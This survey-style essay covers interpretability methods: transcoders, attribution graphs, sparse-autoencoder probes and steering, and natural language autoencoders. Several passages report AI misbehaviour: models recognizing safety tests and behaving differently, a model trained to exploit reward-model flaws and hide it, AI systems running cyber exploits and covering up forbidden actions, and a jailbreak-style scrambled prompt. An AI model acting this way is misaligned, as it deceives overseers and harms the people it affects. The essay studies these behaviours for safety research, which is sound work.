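link from *i* to *j* = fᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

The strength of a link between two latents is the earlier latent's activation on the current input multiplied by the match between the direction it writes along and the direction the later latent reads along. With an activation of 3 and a match of 0.4, the link is 1.2. On another input where the activation is 1, the link is 0.4. The match doesn't change between inputs because it depends only on the trained weights. To find a circuit, a researcher starts from a late latent, keeps its largest incoming links, and does the same for the latents those links come from.

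The same multiplication shows how strongly each token would directly activate a latent. For one latent in the small model GPT-2, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are endings of mostly Polish surnames. Dunefsky and colleagues used this method to guess what latents do without looking at the text that activates them. Working backwards from one latent in the ninth layer, they found earlier latents for an opening bracket, a surname, a year and a semicolon. They guessed that it responded to semicolons in citations, such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", and the text that activated it most strongly confirmed this. This is better evidence than an ordinary case study, because an analyst who has already seen the examples can easily find a circuit that fits them.

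Switching from autoencoders to transcoders does little harm to readability. In a blind comparison of 50 latents of each kind from Pythia-410M, the researchers found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder latents and 38 autoencoder latents. On three models of up to 1.4 billion weights, transcoders also preserved the models' predictions at least as well as autoencoders at a given sparsity. However, the researchers had tuned the learning rate on transcoders, which may have put the autoencoders at a disadvantage.

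The researchers also revisited a circuit that others had studied using neurons. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 has to continue with a number above 37. The researchers ranked transcoder latents and neurons in the most important MLP layer by how much they varied across such prompts, and kept only the top few. A handful of latents, each active on a range of years and promoting the years after it, recovered most of the model's performance, and it took many more neurons to match them. But adding the 24th latent, which promoted all years about equally, made performance drop sharply. The full transcoder performed worse than the original model.

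*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) reports a larger comparison of transcoders with autoencoders trained on MLP outputs. It also tests a skip transcoder, which adds a linear map from input to output so that the latents don't have to reproduce the layer's linear part. A language model predicted from each latent's label which passages would activate it. Its predictions in Gemma 2 2B were right 79.6% of the time for skip transcoders and 75.8% for autoencoders, compared with 80.9% and 70.2% in Pythia-160M. Gemma's prediction loss rose by 0.53% when the skip transcoder was substituted in and by 1.60% with the autoencoder.

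In Pythia-160M, ordinary transcoders were easier to label than autoencoders but increased the loss slightly more, by 1.23% compared with 1.10%. Adding a skip connection lowers the increase to 0.73%, but it does so by sending part of the computation through a dense map that has no latents to label. Paulo and colleagues left the interpretation of that map for later work. They still recommend that researchers stop training autoencoders on MLP outputs. That seems to me the right engineering choice for tracing circuits, even if one doubts the labels.

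### Attribution graphs

With a separate transcoder for each layer, a circuit can contain long runs of nearly identical latents. On an analogy prompt that ends with "Copenhagen", *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) found a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen latents, each amplifying the next. The paper therefore uses a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. This collapsed the seven steps into latents at the first layer. The resulting graph is much easier to read, but it gets the mechanism wrong if the original model really does amplify the signal step by step.

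A replacement model uses the transcoder's output in place of every MLP layer. For an 18-layer research model, the largest cross-layer transcoder had 10 million latents, of which 88 were active on an average token. The replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The test excluded easy cases by using only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. The choice of prompts greatly affects the rate of agreement. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a replacement for a model with 0.6 billion weights agreed with the original 98.7% of the time on that study's prompts.

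A model that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model, which adds the reconstruction errors back in and reuses the attention patterns from the original run. Its output matches the original's exactly only because this corrects every difference, so the match is not evidence that the two models work the same way.

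An attribution graph maps this local model on one prompt. Its nodes are the active latents, the prompt's tokens, the reconstruction errors and the possible outputs. Links like the one above connect them, with the frozen attention patterns carrying information between tokens. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes while losing a fifth of the explained behaviour. Researchers then group latents with similar roles by hand.

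*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents. Its introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or through a memorized direct association between Dallas and Austin.

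The graph had both a two-step route and a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. In the two-step route, latents for Dallas activated latents for Texas, while latents for the word "capital" activated a group that promotes naming a capital. The Texas and capital-naming groups then both promoted "Austin".

After fixing their groups of latents, the researchers tested the graph on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but barely affected the capital-naming group, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the capital-naming group made the model give answers that were not capitals. When the researchers replaced the Texas group with the California latents from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". If the answer had come only from the shortcut, replacing the Texas group should have made no difference.

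Some graphs showed the model planning a rhyme before it wrote the line, although the researchers had expected it to choose one only at the line's end. In a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing them and activating a latent for "green" changed the ending, but only when the team made the edit at the line break. The team found such planning latents in about half of the poems they examined.

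Ameisen and colleagues found that the same model, when adding 36 and 59, estimated the sum along one set of paths and worked out its last digit along another. When they suppressed the latents for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. When they suppressed the latents for a number ending in 9, it answered 91, though adding 6 to 6 in the last column would have given 92.

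Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases the findings cover only a small fraction of what the model is doing. The cases are good evidence that such mechanisms exist, but only weak evidence of how often the model uses them.

More systematic tests gave mixed results. When Ameisen and colleagues ablated one latent and measured the change in another, the size of the effect had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graph predicted. When they made the same edits in the local replacement model and the original, the two responses pointed in similar directions one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but diverged considerably over further layers. A graph is therefore more reliable for short-range effects than for a chain that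 runs the length of the model.

Other groups can now build these graphs. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode published joint replications and extensions on Neuronpedia. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides open software for training cross-layer transcoders. Training one for the 1-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2 took 17 hours on a machine with eight graphics processors. In *CLT-Forge*'s graphs for that model and GPT-2, about 80% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes.

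### Attention and error nodes

Attribution graphs originally showed the information that attention moved from one token to another, but not why attention moved it. Ameisen and colleagues wrote that this made the graphs essentially useless in many cases. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph correctly attributed this to the earlier "Sally", but didn't show why the model attended to that token. On a multiple-choice question, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but omitted the computation that identified B as the correct answer.

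Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in much of this gap four months later. An attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer, gives each earlier token a score for how much to draw from it. The score comes from multiplying the current token's activation by the earlier token's activation, with a fixed table of weights, W, in between. Writing both activations as sums of latents turns the score into a sum over pairs:

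contribution of one pair = fᵢ × gⱼ × (dᵢ · W dⱼ)

Here fᵢ is the activation of a latent on the current token and gⱼ that of a latent on the earlier one. In the example about Aunt Sally, one important pair matched a latent for names of aunts and uncles on the second "Aunt" with the same kind of latent on "Sally". Removing that latent from "Sally" in the relevant heads led the model to predict common names for aunts instead. In the multiple-choice question, the heads responded to a latent that marks correct answers. Moving that latent to a wrong option changed the model's answer to that option.

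To track individual heads, Kamath and colleagues went back to sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, so their links through MLP layers again depend on the particular input, a problem that transcoders had solved. The scores also only partly explain where a head attends, because earlier tokens compete for attention and a head may attend to one token mainly because the others scored badly. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) instead looks for small sets of directions that account for a head's scores, and it found readable ones in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B.

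Error nodes are harder to deal with because they have no incoming links and no labels. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a request for password-stealing software, written with scrambled spelling and capitals to get past the model's safety training. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace what had triggered the refusal. The transcoder's training data contained little text like that. People trying to misuse a model often write strange prompts on purpose, so the graphs may be least informative where a safety team most needs them.

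The graphs also show only active latents, but inactive ones can matter too. Claude 3.5 Haiku has latents that make it more likely to decline to answer, and recognizing a familiar name suppresses them. To explain why the model invented an answer, a researcher has to know why those latents were off. Researchers found these latents by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", but that method works only if someone already suspects what to compare.

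### Edits that work by an unusual route

All these circuits rely on edits for confirmation, so it matters what a successful edit proves. An edit that starts from the model's own activation keeps the reconstruction error in place, and Lamsiyah and colleagues write it in a form that covers any number of latents at once:

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

Here *h* is the activation, *D* is the table of the latents' directions, and *z* and *z′* are the lists of latent activations before and after the edit. Keeping the error ensures that a change in the output isn't caused by the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction. But any information about the concept in the error also remains, so switching off a latent may not remove the concept. The edited activation may also be unlike any the model produces by itself, which may make the later layers respond in ways they normally never would.

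Makelov and colleagues showed in 2024 how this can mislead researchers, as a small made-up example illustrates. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 on all ordinary text, though changing it would strongly affect later layers. The model classifies reviews using other activations. A researcher picks the direction halfway between the two entries and edits a positive review's activation to match a negative one's along that direction. The activation goes from (1, 0) to (0, −1). The change in the second entry affects the later layers, and the model classifies the review as negative. The edit produces the expected output, but through a route the model never uses on ordinary text.

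Latents should be less prone to this than directions chosen for their effect on the output, because pointing a latent towards an entry that is always 0 only adds to the autoencoder's reconstruction error. A small component in that direction could still survive training, though, and a strong edit would magnify it. The edits to Claude 3.5 Haiku were often strong, suppressing latents by setting them to negative multiples of their usual values, even though these latents are never negative on real text. The answer "Sacramento" is too specific to result from general damage, but that alone doesn't rule out a dormant route.

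Some of the confirmations are also weaker than they look. Lindsey and colleagues explain that their procedure holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so the direct effects on latents before that layer automatically agree with the graph. They put more weight on changes in the model's answers. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend using naturally occurring values, comparing each edit with others of the same size, and checking for side effects. They add that a failed edit can also mislead, because a model with two routes to an answer may still reach it after losing the route it was using.

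A latent can also predict a behaviour well without giving researchers much control over it. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) looked for latents associated with wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in two Gemma 3 models. They screened out latents that tracked the format, the topic or the letter of the answer. Editing the rest corrected more answers than editing random active latents, but it rarely changed an answer. The direction of the effect was also unstable when they reworded the prompt or reordered the options. They edited one latent at a time, while the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku involved editing whole groups, which may explain some of the difference in results.

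Connections between latents may help researchers choose which ones to edit. The match between two transcoder latents is a poor guide by itself, because millions of latents share a residual stream and many pairs match by accident without ever being active together. Ameisen and colleagues therefore multiply each match by the earlier latent's average activation, weighted toward tokens on which the later latent is strongly active. This removes many accidental links but also hides cases where one latent keeps another inactive.

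In notes from May 2026, Anthropic describes two latents that both seemed to mean "green" and were active when a model answered a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer to "red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second latent's strongest weighted connections led to latents for colour codes in web pages, and suppressing it did change the answer when the question asked for the code for green.

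The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents, where only one latent in each group affected the answer to a given prompt, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank them. On a scale where 0 means always ranking the right latent first and guessing would average 0.5, it scored 0.457 using the passages that most activated each latent. Adding the connections improved the score to 0.381, and adding the output tokens that each latent promotes improved it to 0.355. The connections therefore help identify which latents matter, but even a capable model given all this information was often wrong.

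## The case that other tools do the work better

A researcher who wants to detect one known property, or push a model towards one known behaviour, can usually avoid choosing among similar latents by collecting some examples and building a tool directly from them. Critics think that before the field puts much more effort into sparse autoencoders, they should at least be competitive with such tools.

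Part of their reasoning is that researchers have no list of a model's true features to check a dictionary against, and it is hard to say what a better reconstruction at the same sparsity newly allows a person to do. A practical task at least gives a clear result. If dictionaries will eventually help with something as hard as catching a deceptive model, they should already make some easier task possible, or at least do it about as well as the alternatives.

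### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a test of this kind in March 2025. The task was to recognize prompts from users who want help doing harm, and the team chose it expecting dictionaries to have an advantage. Some of the prompts included a jailbreak, extra text meant to get past a model's safety training. A prompt counted as harmful whether or not the jailbreak worked.

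The standard tool for this is a linear probe, which gives each prompt a score:

score = w · x + b

Here x is an activation, and training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the constant b. The team compared this with a sparse probe, which uses only *k* latents:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ + b

One way they chose the *k* latents was to take those whose average activation differed most between harmful and harmless training prompts. They predicted that the ordinary probe would do well on familiar data but that the sparse one would do better on unfamiliar data. An ordinary probe can use every entry of the activation, so it can pick up accidental differences between the two sets of training prompts. A probe restricted to a few meaningful latents should be less likely to pick these up.

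The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from one public collection with harmless ones from another. The 3,850 examples in the hardest test came from different collections and used jailbreaks absent from training. The team also added decoys, which made a harmful-looking request innocent by, for example, asking only how many words it contained. All activations came from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

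The prediction was wrong. The ordinary probe ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one about 99.9% of the time on the unfamiliar data. A probe on a single latent could not fit the training set. With around 20 latents, the sparse probe fitted it and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The team suspected its dictionaries had been trained on too little conversation, and training them further on chat data closed about half the gap.

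Some of the remaining gap comes from reconstruction error. When the team trained an ordinary probe on the reconstruction x̂ instead of x, its score (where 1 is perfect) fell by 0.0018 on familiar test data but by 0.048 on unfamiliar data.

Smith and colleagues were unsure what explained the rest. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the dictionary may have missed or distorted the relevant ones. Latents may also capture accidental differences as cleanly as real ones. That would undermine the original prediction even for a perfect dictionary, because a latent with one clear meaning can still be the wrong one to rely on.

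The team had found such a latent. It seemed to respond to question marks, and it was one of the best at separating the two training collections because only the harmless one contained questions. The team discovered this flaw in the data by inspecting latents and fixed it before the comparison, so the dictionary contributed to the success of the ordinary probe that outperformed it.

They decided to give fundamental work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but keep the method in their toolkit. One result alone would not have led them to do this, but other groups were also reporting disappointing results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes over many datasets, including conditions that should have favoured latents, such as scarce examples, wrong labels and unfamiliar test data. Probes that used latents did better only rarely, mostly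 when many of the labels were wrong. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes these results as "substantially more negative" than those in an earlier, more hopeful post by the team.

Kantamneni and colleagues also found latents useful for spotting bad data. One latent predicted whether a sentence was grammatical about as accurately as the official labels, which were full of errors. But simpler methods could expose the same kinds of problem, such as running a linear probe over ordinary text and reading the passages it scores highest. Smith and colleagues think this would probably have revealed their question marks too. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both studies, so the two studies are not fully independent evidence.

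Other studies have found that latents make better classifiers than the alternatives, but the disagreement is partly due to which alternatives were tested. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, one favourable study of Gemma models compared latents with a baseline that used only the activation on the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues added a stronger baseline that learns how much weight to give each token, the advantage of latents pooled over the whole text shrank. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that this may not explain the whole disagreement, since the models, data and ways of choosing latents may also differ. Latents also sometimes win on unfamiliar data, where the filtered classifier of Dugan and colleagues beat an ordinary neural detector at recognizing AI-written text. Still, correcting the baselines has mostly made dictionaries look worse.

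### Changing what a model writes

For steering, the simple rival is a difference of means. Researchers collect activations on texts that have a property and on texts that lack it, average each group, and subtract:

v = (average x with the property) − (average x without it)

Adding a multiple of v to the model's activations then pushes the model towards the property. Computing v takes two averages and a subtraction, with no dictionary to train or label.

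*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, compares many ways to make a model bring a chosen concept, such as baseball, into its answers to ordinary instructions. GPT-4o rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall rating is the harmonic mean:

rating = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall rating of 1.5, but a zero on any of the three makes the overall rating zero. A method therefore scores zero if it forces baseball into an answer so strongly that the sentences become incoherent. Sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines, and asking for the concept in the prompt was by far the most effective method.

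Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, reply that this was unfair to the dictionaries. *AxBench* relied on existing Neuronpedia labels, and by their account it used a single steering strength for every latent. They instead matched latents to the tags on posts at Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. For each tag, they looked for a latent that was active on a large enough share of the tokens in posts with that tag, but not in other posts. They then discarded latents that seemed to have little effect on the output, kept the 50 best matches, and tuned the strength for each one.

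Latents chosen this way came close to *AxBench*'s reference score for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. They still did worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen note that prompting has an advantage because developers train models to follow instructions, though they accept that this hardly matters to most people who just want the result.

The study gives good evidence that the original comparison understated what latents can do, but it is a weaker defence of the trade as a whole. The procedure needs labelled posts, and anyone with labelled posts could use them to compute a difference of means. Keeping the best 50 matches also favours concepts that the dictionary contains, while a user with a particular concept in mind may find no good latent for it.

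CLaS-Bench, a 2026 benchmark, compared two ways to control the language in which Llama 3.1 8B answers, a plain difference of means and a version that used a sparse autoencoder. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that the plain method scored 84.5 on a combined measure of language and relevance, and the sparse autoencoder version scored 42.3. The sparse autoencoder may not be responsible for the whole gap, because the methods also differed in the layers available to them, the selection procedure, and the layer selected, which was 20 for the plain method and 25 for the other.

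There is a simple reason to expect some gap. Every activation is the sum of its reconstruction and its reconstruction error, so the same is true of averages:

v = (difference in average latent activations, each multiplied by its direction) + (difference in average reconstruction error)

Steering through the dictionary keeps the part of the steering vector that its latents capture and drops the rest. That helps if the rest is noise, or if the researcher can find and remove unwanted latents from the part it keeps. If the dictionary represents the property poorly, steering this way also drops some of the signal.

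### The pragmatic programme

By December 2025 the DeepMind team had turned these results into a general policy. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that they had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering and would work on problems they considered important for making advanced AI go well. They recommend that each project have a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards the real goal. They also recommend trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probes and reading the model's written reasoning, and designing more complex ones only when those fail. The team still allows open-ended exploration, but after about two weeks it looks for a task that can confirm what it seems to have found.

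The main example comes from Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, apparently because the model had become much better at recognizing tests. Researchers computed a vector from the difference in activations between two prompts, one about being tested and one about talking to a real user. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did not beat this vector, despite years of work on finding cleaner directions.

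Nanda and colleagues criticize their own work on dictionaries. They spent much of 2024 reducing reconstruction error at a given sparsity, but in hindsight they could not say how much error was acceptable or what reducing it would let anyone do. They learned more once they tried to use the dictionaries.

Their findings were partly favourable. They call sparse autoencoders a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery and credit them with helping to reveal a model's hidden goal and its representations of which people and things it knows about. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on the new policy, Nanda called them "actually pretty great" for suggesting unexpected hypotheses but said they performed worse than probes and steering vectors when the concept was already known. Peng and colleagues made almost the same distinction when they defended dictionaries for discovery. The two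 sides disagree more about how much investment dictionaries justify than about where they work.

### Natural language autoencoders

Discovery was the dictionary's strongest ground, and in May 2026 a new method began to compete there as well. A natural language autoencoder also converts an activation into something readable and then tries to rebuild the activation, but the readable part is a passage of ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how Anthropic built one from two modified copies of the model under study:

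- The verbalizer receives an activation in the place where a token's list of numbers would normally go, and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens.
- The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one being studied, reads the explanation and produces an activation.

Neither can do this at first, so both copies begin with practice on summaries. Claude Opus 4.5 summarizes snippets of text, the verbalizer learns to produce each summary from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. Then the main training begins. The verbalizer writes several explanations of an activation and earns a higher reward for those from which the reconstructor gets closer to the original:

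reward = −‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here h is the activation, z is the explanation, and AR(z) is the reconstruction. Meanwhile, the reconstructor trains on the same explanations to reduce the same error. The reconstructions account for about 30–40% of the variation in the activations after the practice stage, and 60–80% by the end.

Like a sparse autoencoder's objective, this one has no term that rewards explanations for being true. The two copies could develop a code that people cannot read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French, and the reconstructions got only slightly worse. In early experiments without the practice stage, the explanations in some runs degenerated into garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving.

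The method helped researchers trace a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the explanations described the user as a Russian speaker well before the reply, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. The researchers then suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

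Anthropic also used the explanations to look for signs that Claude recognizes a test without mentioning it. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), its summary for general readers, reports such signs in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding, though Claude didn't mention a test in any of them. The figure was 26% for problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and under 1% for real conversations. Nobody can observe what the model had recognized, so the researchers changed the conditions and checked whether the measure changed too. More realistic prompts tended to lower it, and steering the model towards or away from awareness of tests moved it in the expected direction. This supports using the measure to compare tests, but not treating 26% as an estimate of how often Claude knew it was being tested.

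The most direct comparison with dictionaries is an auditing game. Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit known flaws in the reward models that score chatbots' answers during training, and to hide this. The flaws came from fake documents about an invented Oxford study and included a preference for chocolate in recipes. An AI agent then investigated the model and won if it discovered the motive behind the odd behaviour.

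Without access to the training data, agents with a natural language autoencoder won 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any version of the game. They had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not for the idea of exploiting a reward model. In earlier work, agents had succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on text that included the fake documents and failed with one trained without them. A sparse autoencoder may therefore miss a concept that is rare or absent in its training data, which is a weakness in a tool meant to find the unexpected.

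Both tools in this game were trained only on generic text, but the comparison was not quite even because the natural language autoencoder started as a copy of the target model. It therefore began with whatever the target had learned about the fake study, while the dictionary had to learn everything from activations. This advantage would also be available in practice, since an auditor could copy any model whose weights are available. The choice of layer also mattered a great deal, because a version trained on a later layer produced text that mentioned specific habits but not reward models. The agent still failed about six times in seven, which is too often for a dependable auditor.

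The method takes a lot of compute to train, and far more to run than a trained dictionary. Training involves reinforcement learning on two copies of a language model, and reading one activation means generating hundreds of tokens. Anthropic considers it impractical to use the method to read every token of a long transcript or to monitor a model throughout training.

The explanations can also be false. One claimed that a prompt about a rabbit contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which it did not. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens are more reliable than those that don't. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training even as the reconstructions improved. Readers can check claims about the prompt against its text, but claims about the model's internal reasoning are much harder to check. *How robust are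 natural language autoencoders* notes that if an explanation describes a baking recipe as a text about dogs, readers can call it implausible but cannot entirely rule out that it reflects the underlying computation.

### Anthropic changes its priorities

Anthropic had led the work on dictionaries and attribution graphs, and for years its interpretability team aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. In December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the previous year. The team now focuses on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on studying model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

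Developers currently learn a lot by reading models' written reasoning, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. If this continues, developers will have to inspect activations to catch problems they can now find by reading.

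Lindsey also points to incidents in which Claude and other AI systems carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Someone has to establish what caused each incident and explain it to the public. The explanation may depend on what was represented inside the model when it acted, and an investigator can often find that out without a complete account of the model's parts.

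These reasons would apply even if full decomposition were going well, so they are weak evidence that it has failed. They do suggest that its benefits are too distant for a team with urgent problems. A year earlier, Nanda and colleagues were harsher, writing that dictionary learning had made limited progress at best towards reverse-engineering and that its approximation error showed no sign of going away.

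### Judging by tasks

Some researchers object to judging interpretability work by its practical payoff. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that understanding a network's mechanisms can make it much easier to work out what is going on, and that the field has made plenty of progress towards simpler and more faithful circuits. A commenter on *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* argues that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and that requiring every project to have a foreseeable payoff steers people away from discoveries as large as theirs. Others in the discussion replied that most progress comes from modest steps.

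*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, argues that the projects that survive under the new policy will be those that score well, whether or not they explain anything. Work on a model's internals takes a lot of resources, and it now has to compete with methods that need few and ignore the internals. The post uses natural language autoencoders as its example, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given sentence, and the sentence may be made up.

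Nanda and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and answered that a task can test understanding. The auditing game does, and so does any prediction that could turn out false. For example, if a single direction in the activations makes a model refuse harmful requests, removing that direction should make it comply. This is a reasonable answer, although an edit can succeed through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. The nearly perfect probe for harmful intent has a similar limitation. It shows that the information is present in the activations, but not whether Gemma uses it or how Gemma computed it.

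Researchers can also use the newer and older tools together. In one test, the user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Natural language explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. To check this, the researchers built an attribution graph. In it, latents for numbers ending in 91 were active on the original problem, before the tool had returned anything, and they outweighed a latent for "ends in 92" on the tool's output.

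## The case that the model's own neurons are readable enough

Researchers train dictionaries and transcoders in the belief that people cannot read a language model's own units. In 2026, researchers at Goodfire, Transluce and Anthropic's fellowship programme challenged that belief, arguing that the neurons in current models are much easier to read than the field concluded in 2023. If they are right, researchers can study the model directly, without training a second network or accounting for reconstruction error.

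### Gated neurons

Part of the change is in the neurons themselves. A ReLU neuron takes a single reading of its input, but most current models use a design called SwiGLU, in which each neuron takes two readings and multiplies them:

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here x is the layer's input, and g and u are two directions fixed during training. SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. The first reading therefore acts as a gate, while the second sets the sign. If the gate reading is 3, SiLU gives about 2.86, so second readings of 2 and −2 produce activations of about 5.7 and −5.7. If the gate reading is −3, either second reading leaves the activation within 0.3 of zero.

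The neuron then multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers, w, and adds the result to the residual stream. Activations of 5.7 and −5.7 push the stream in opposite directions, and quite different texts can cause them. Researchers call each sign of a neuron's activation a pole. Collecting only a neuron's highest activations shows just one pole, while ignoring the sign mixes the two, which can easily make the neuron look polysemantic.

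A neuron can also look confusing if researchers study only the text that activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active on a prompt about password cracking and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John", which is the author's name and the first word of the program John the Ripper. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it works by adding −w. An existing automated description, based on the text that activates the neuron, doesn't mention John.

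### Rereading the classic examples

Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026, makes the most sweeping version of the case, though he calls the essay a working hypothesis. Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In*, the 2020 article that introduced many researchers to superposition, and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company with a commercial stake in the hypothesis. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

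Cammarata's essay argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition, much of which came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014. One of its neurons, which responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, became the standard example of unrelated things sharing a neuron. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese account of the essay, explains how Cammarata's team re-examined that neuron.

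Researchers often study such a neuron by having an algorithm generate the image that activates it most. The training photographs contained many cats and dogs, so the algorithm added whiskers and fur that weren't needed to activate the neuron. The team made the algorithm stay closer to the activations that real photographs produce, and also looked for images that minimize the neuron's activation. Fox faces, flames and the pointed fronts of cars activated the neuron, while balls, round faces and wheels suppressed it, so the team concluded that it detects V shapes.

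The example in *Zoom In* was a circuit that seemed to spread a car feature across several dog neurons. Cammarata and his co-author Chris Olah thought the network was storing the feature there for later neurons to read. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. According to 高, ablation experiments suggested that the "dog" neurons respond to any symmetrical object facing the camera, which helps the network recognize both dogs and cars. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit with the shape superposition would predict.

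InceptionV1's last layer still seemed to have almost no readable neurons. Cammarata attributes this to the model's architecture. With modern design changes, but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* seems to contradict him, reporting that neurons explain AlexNet less well than principal components do, but AlexNet's architecture is even older than InceptionV1's, which could account for the result.

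According to 高, the team also tried to force superposition by cutting a layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network from scratch. The network has no residual stream, so information could not bypass the layer. All ten neurons remained readable, but they detected a broader range of features. For example, one neuron for curves and loops replaced ten that had each detected curves at a different angle.

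This evidence is weaker than it looks because superposition works only for features that are usually absent. Curves appear in almost every photograph, so the superposition hypothesis gives little reason to expect unrelated features in those ten neurons. A better test would examine a layer that has to represent thousands of rare things, such as the names of minor public figures.

### Neurons that grow offshoots

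Cammarata has his own explanation for neurons that respond to several things, which he calls recursive generalization. A neuron starts by detecting one thing, then during training comes to detect something related to it, then something related to that. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would probably call the neuron polysemantic.

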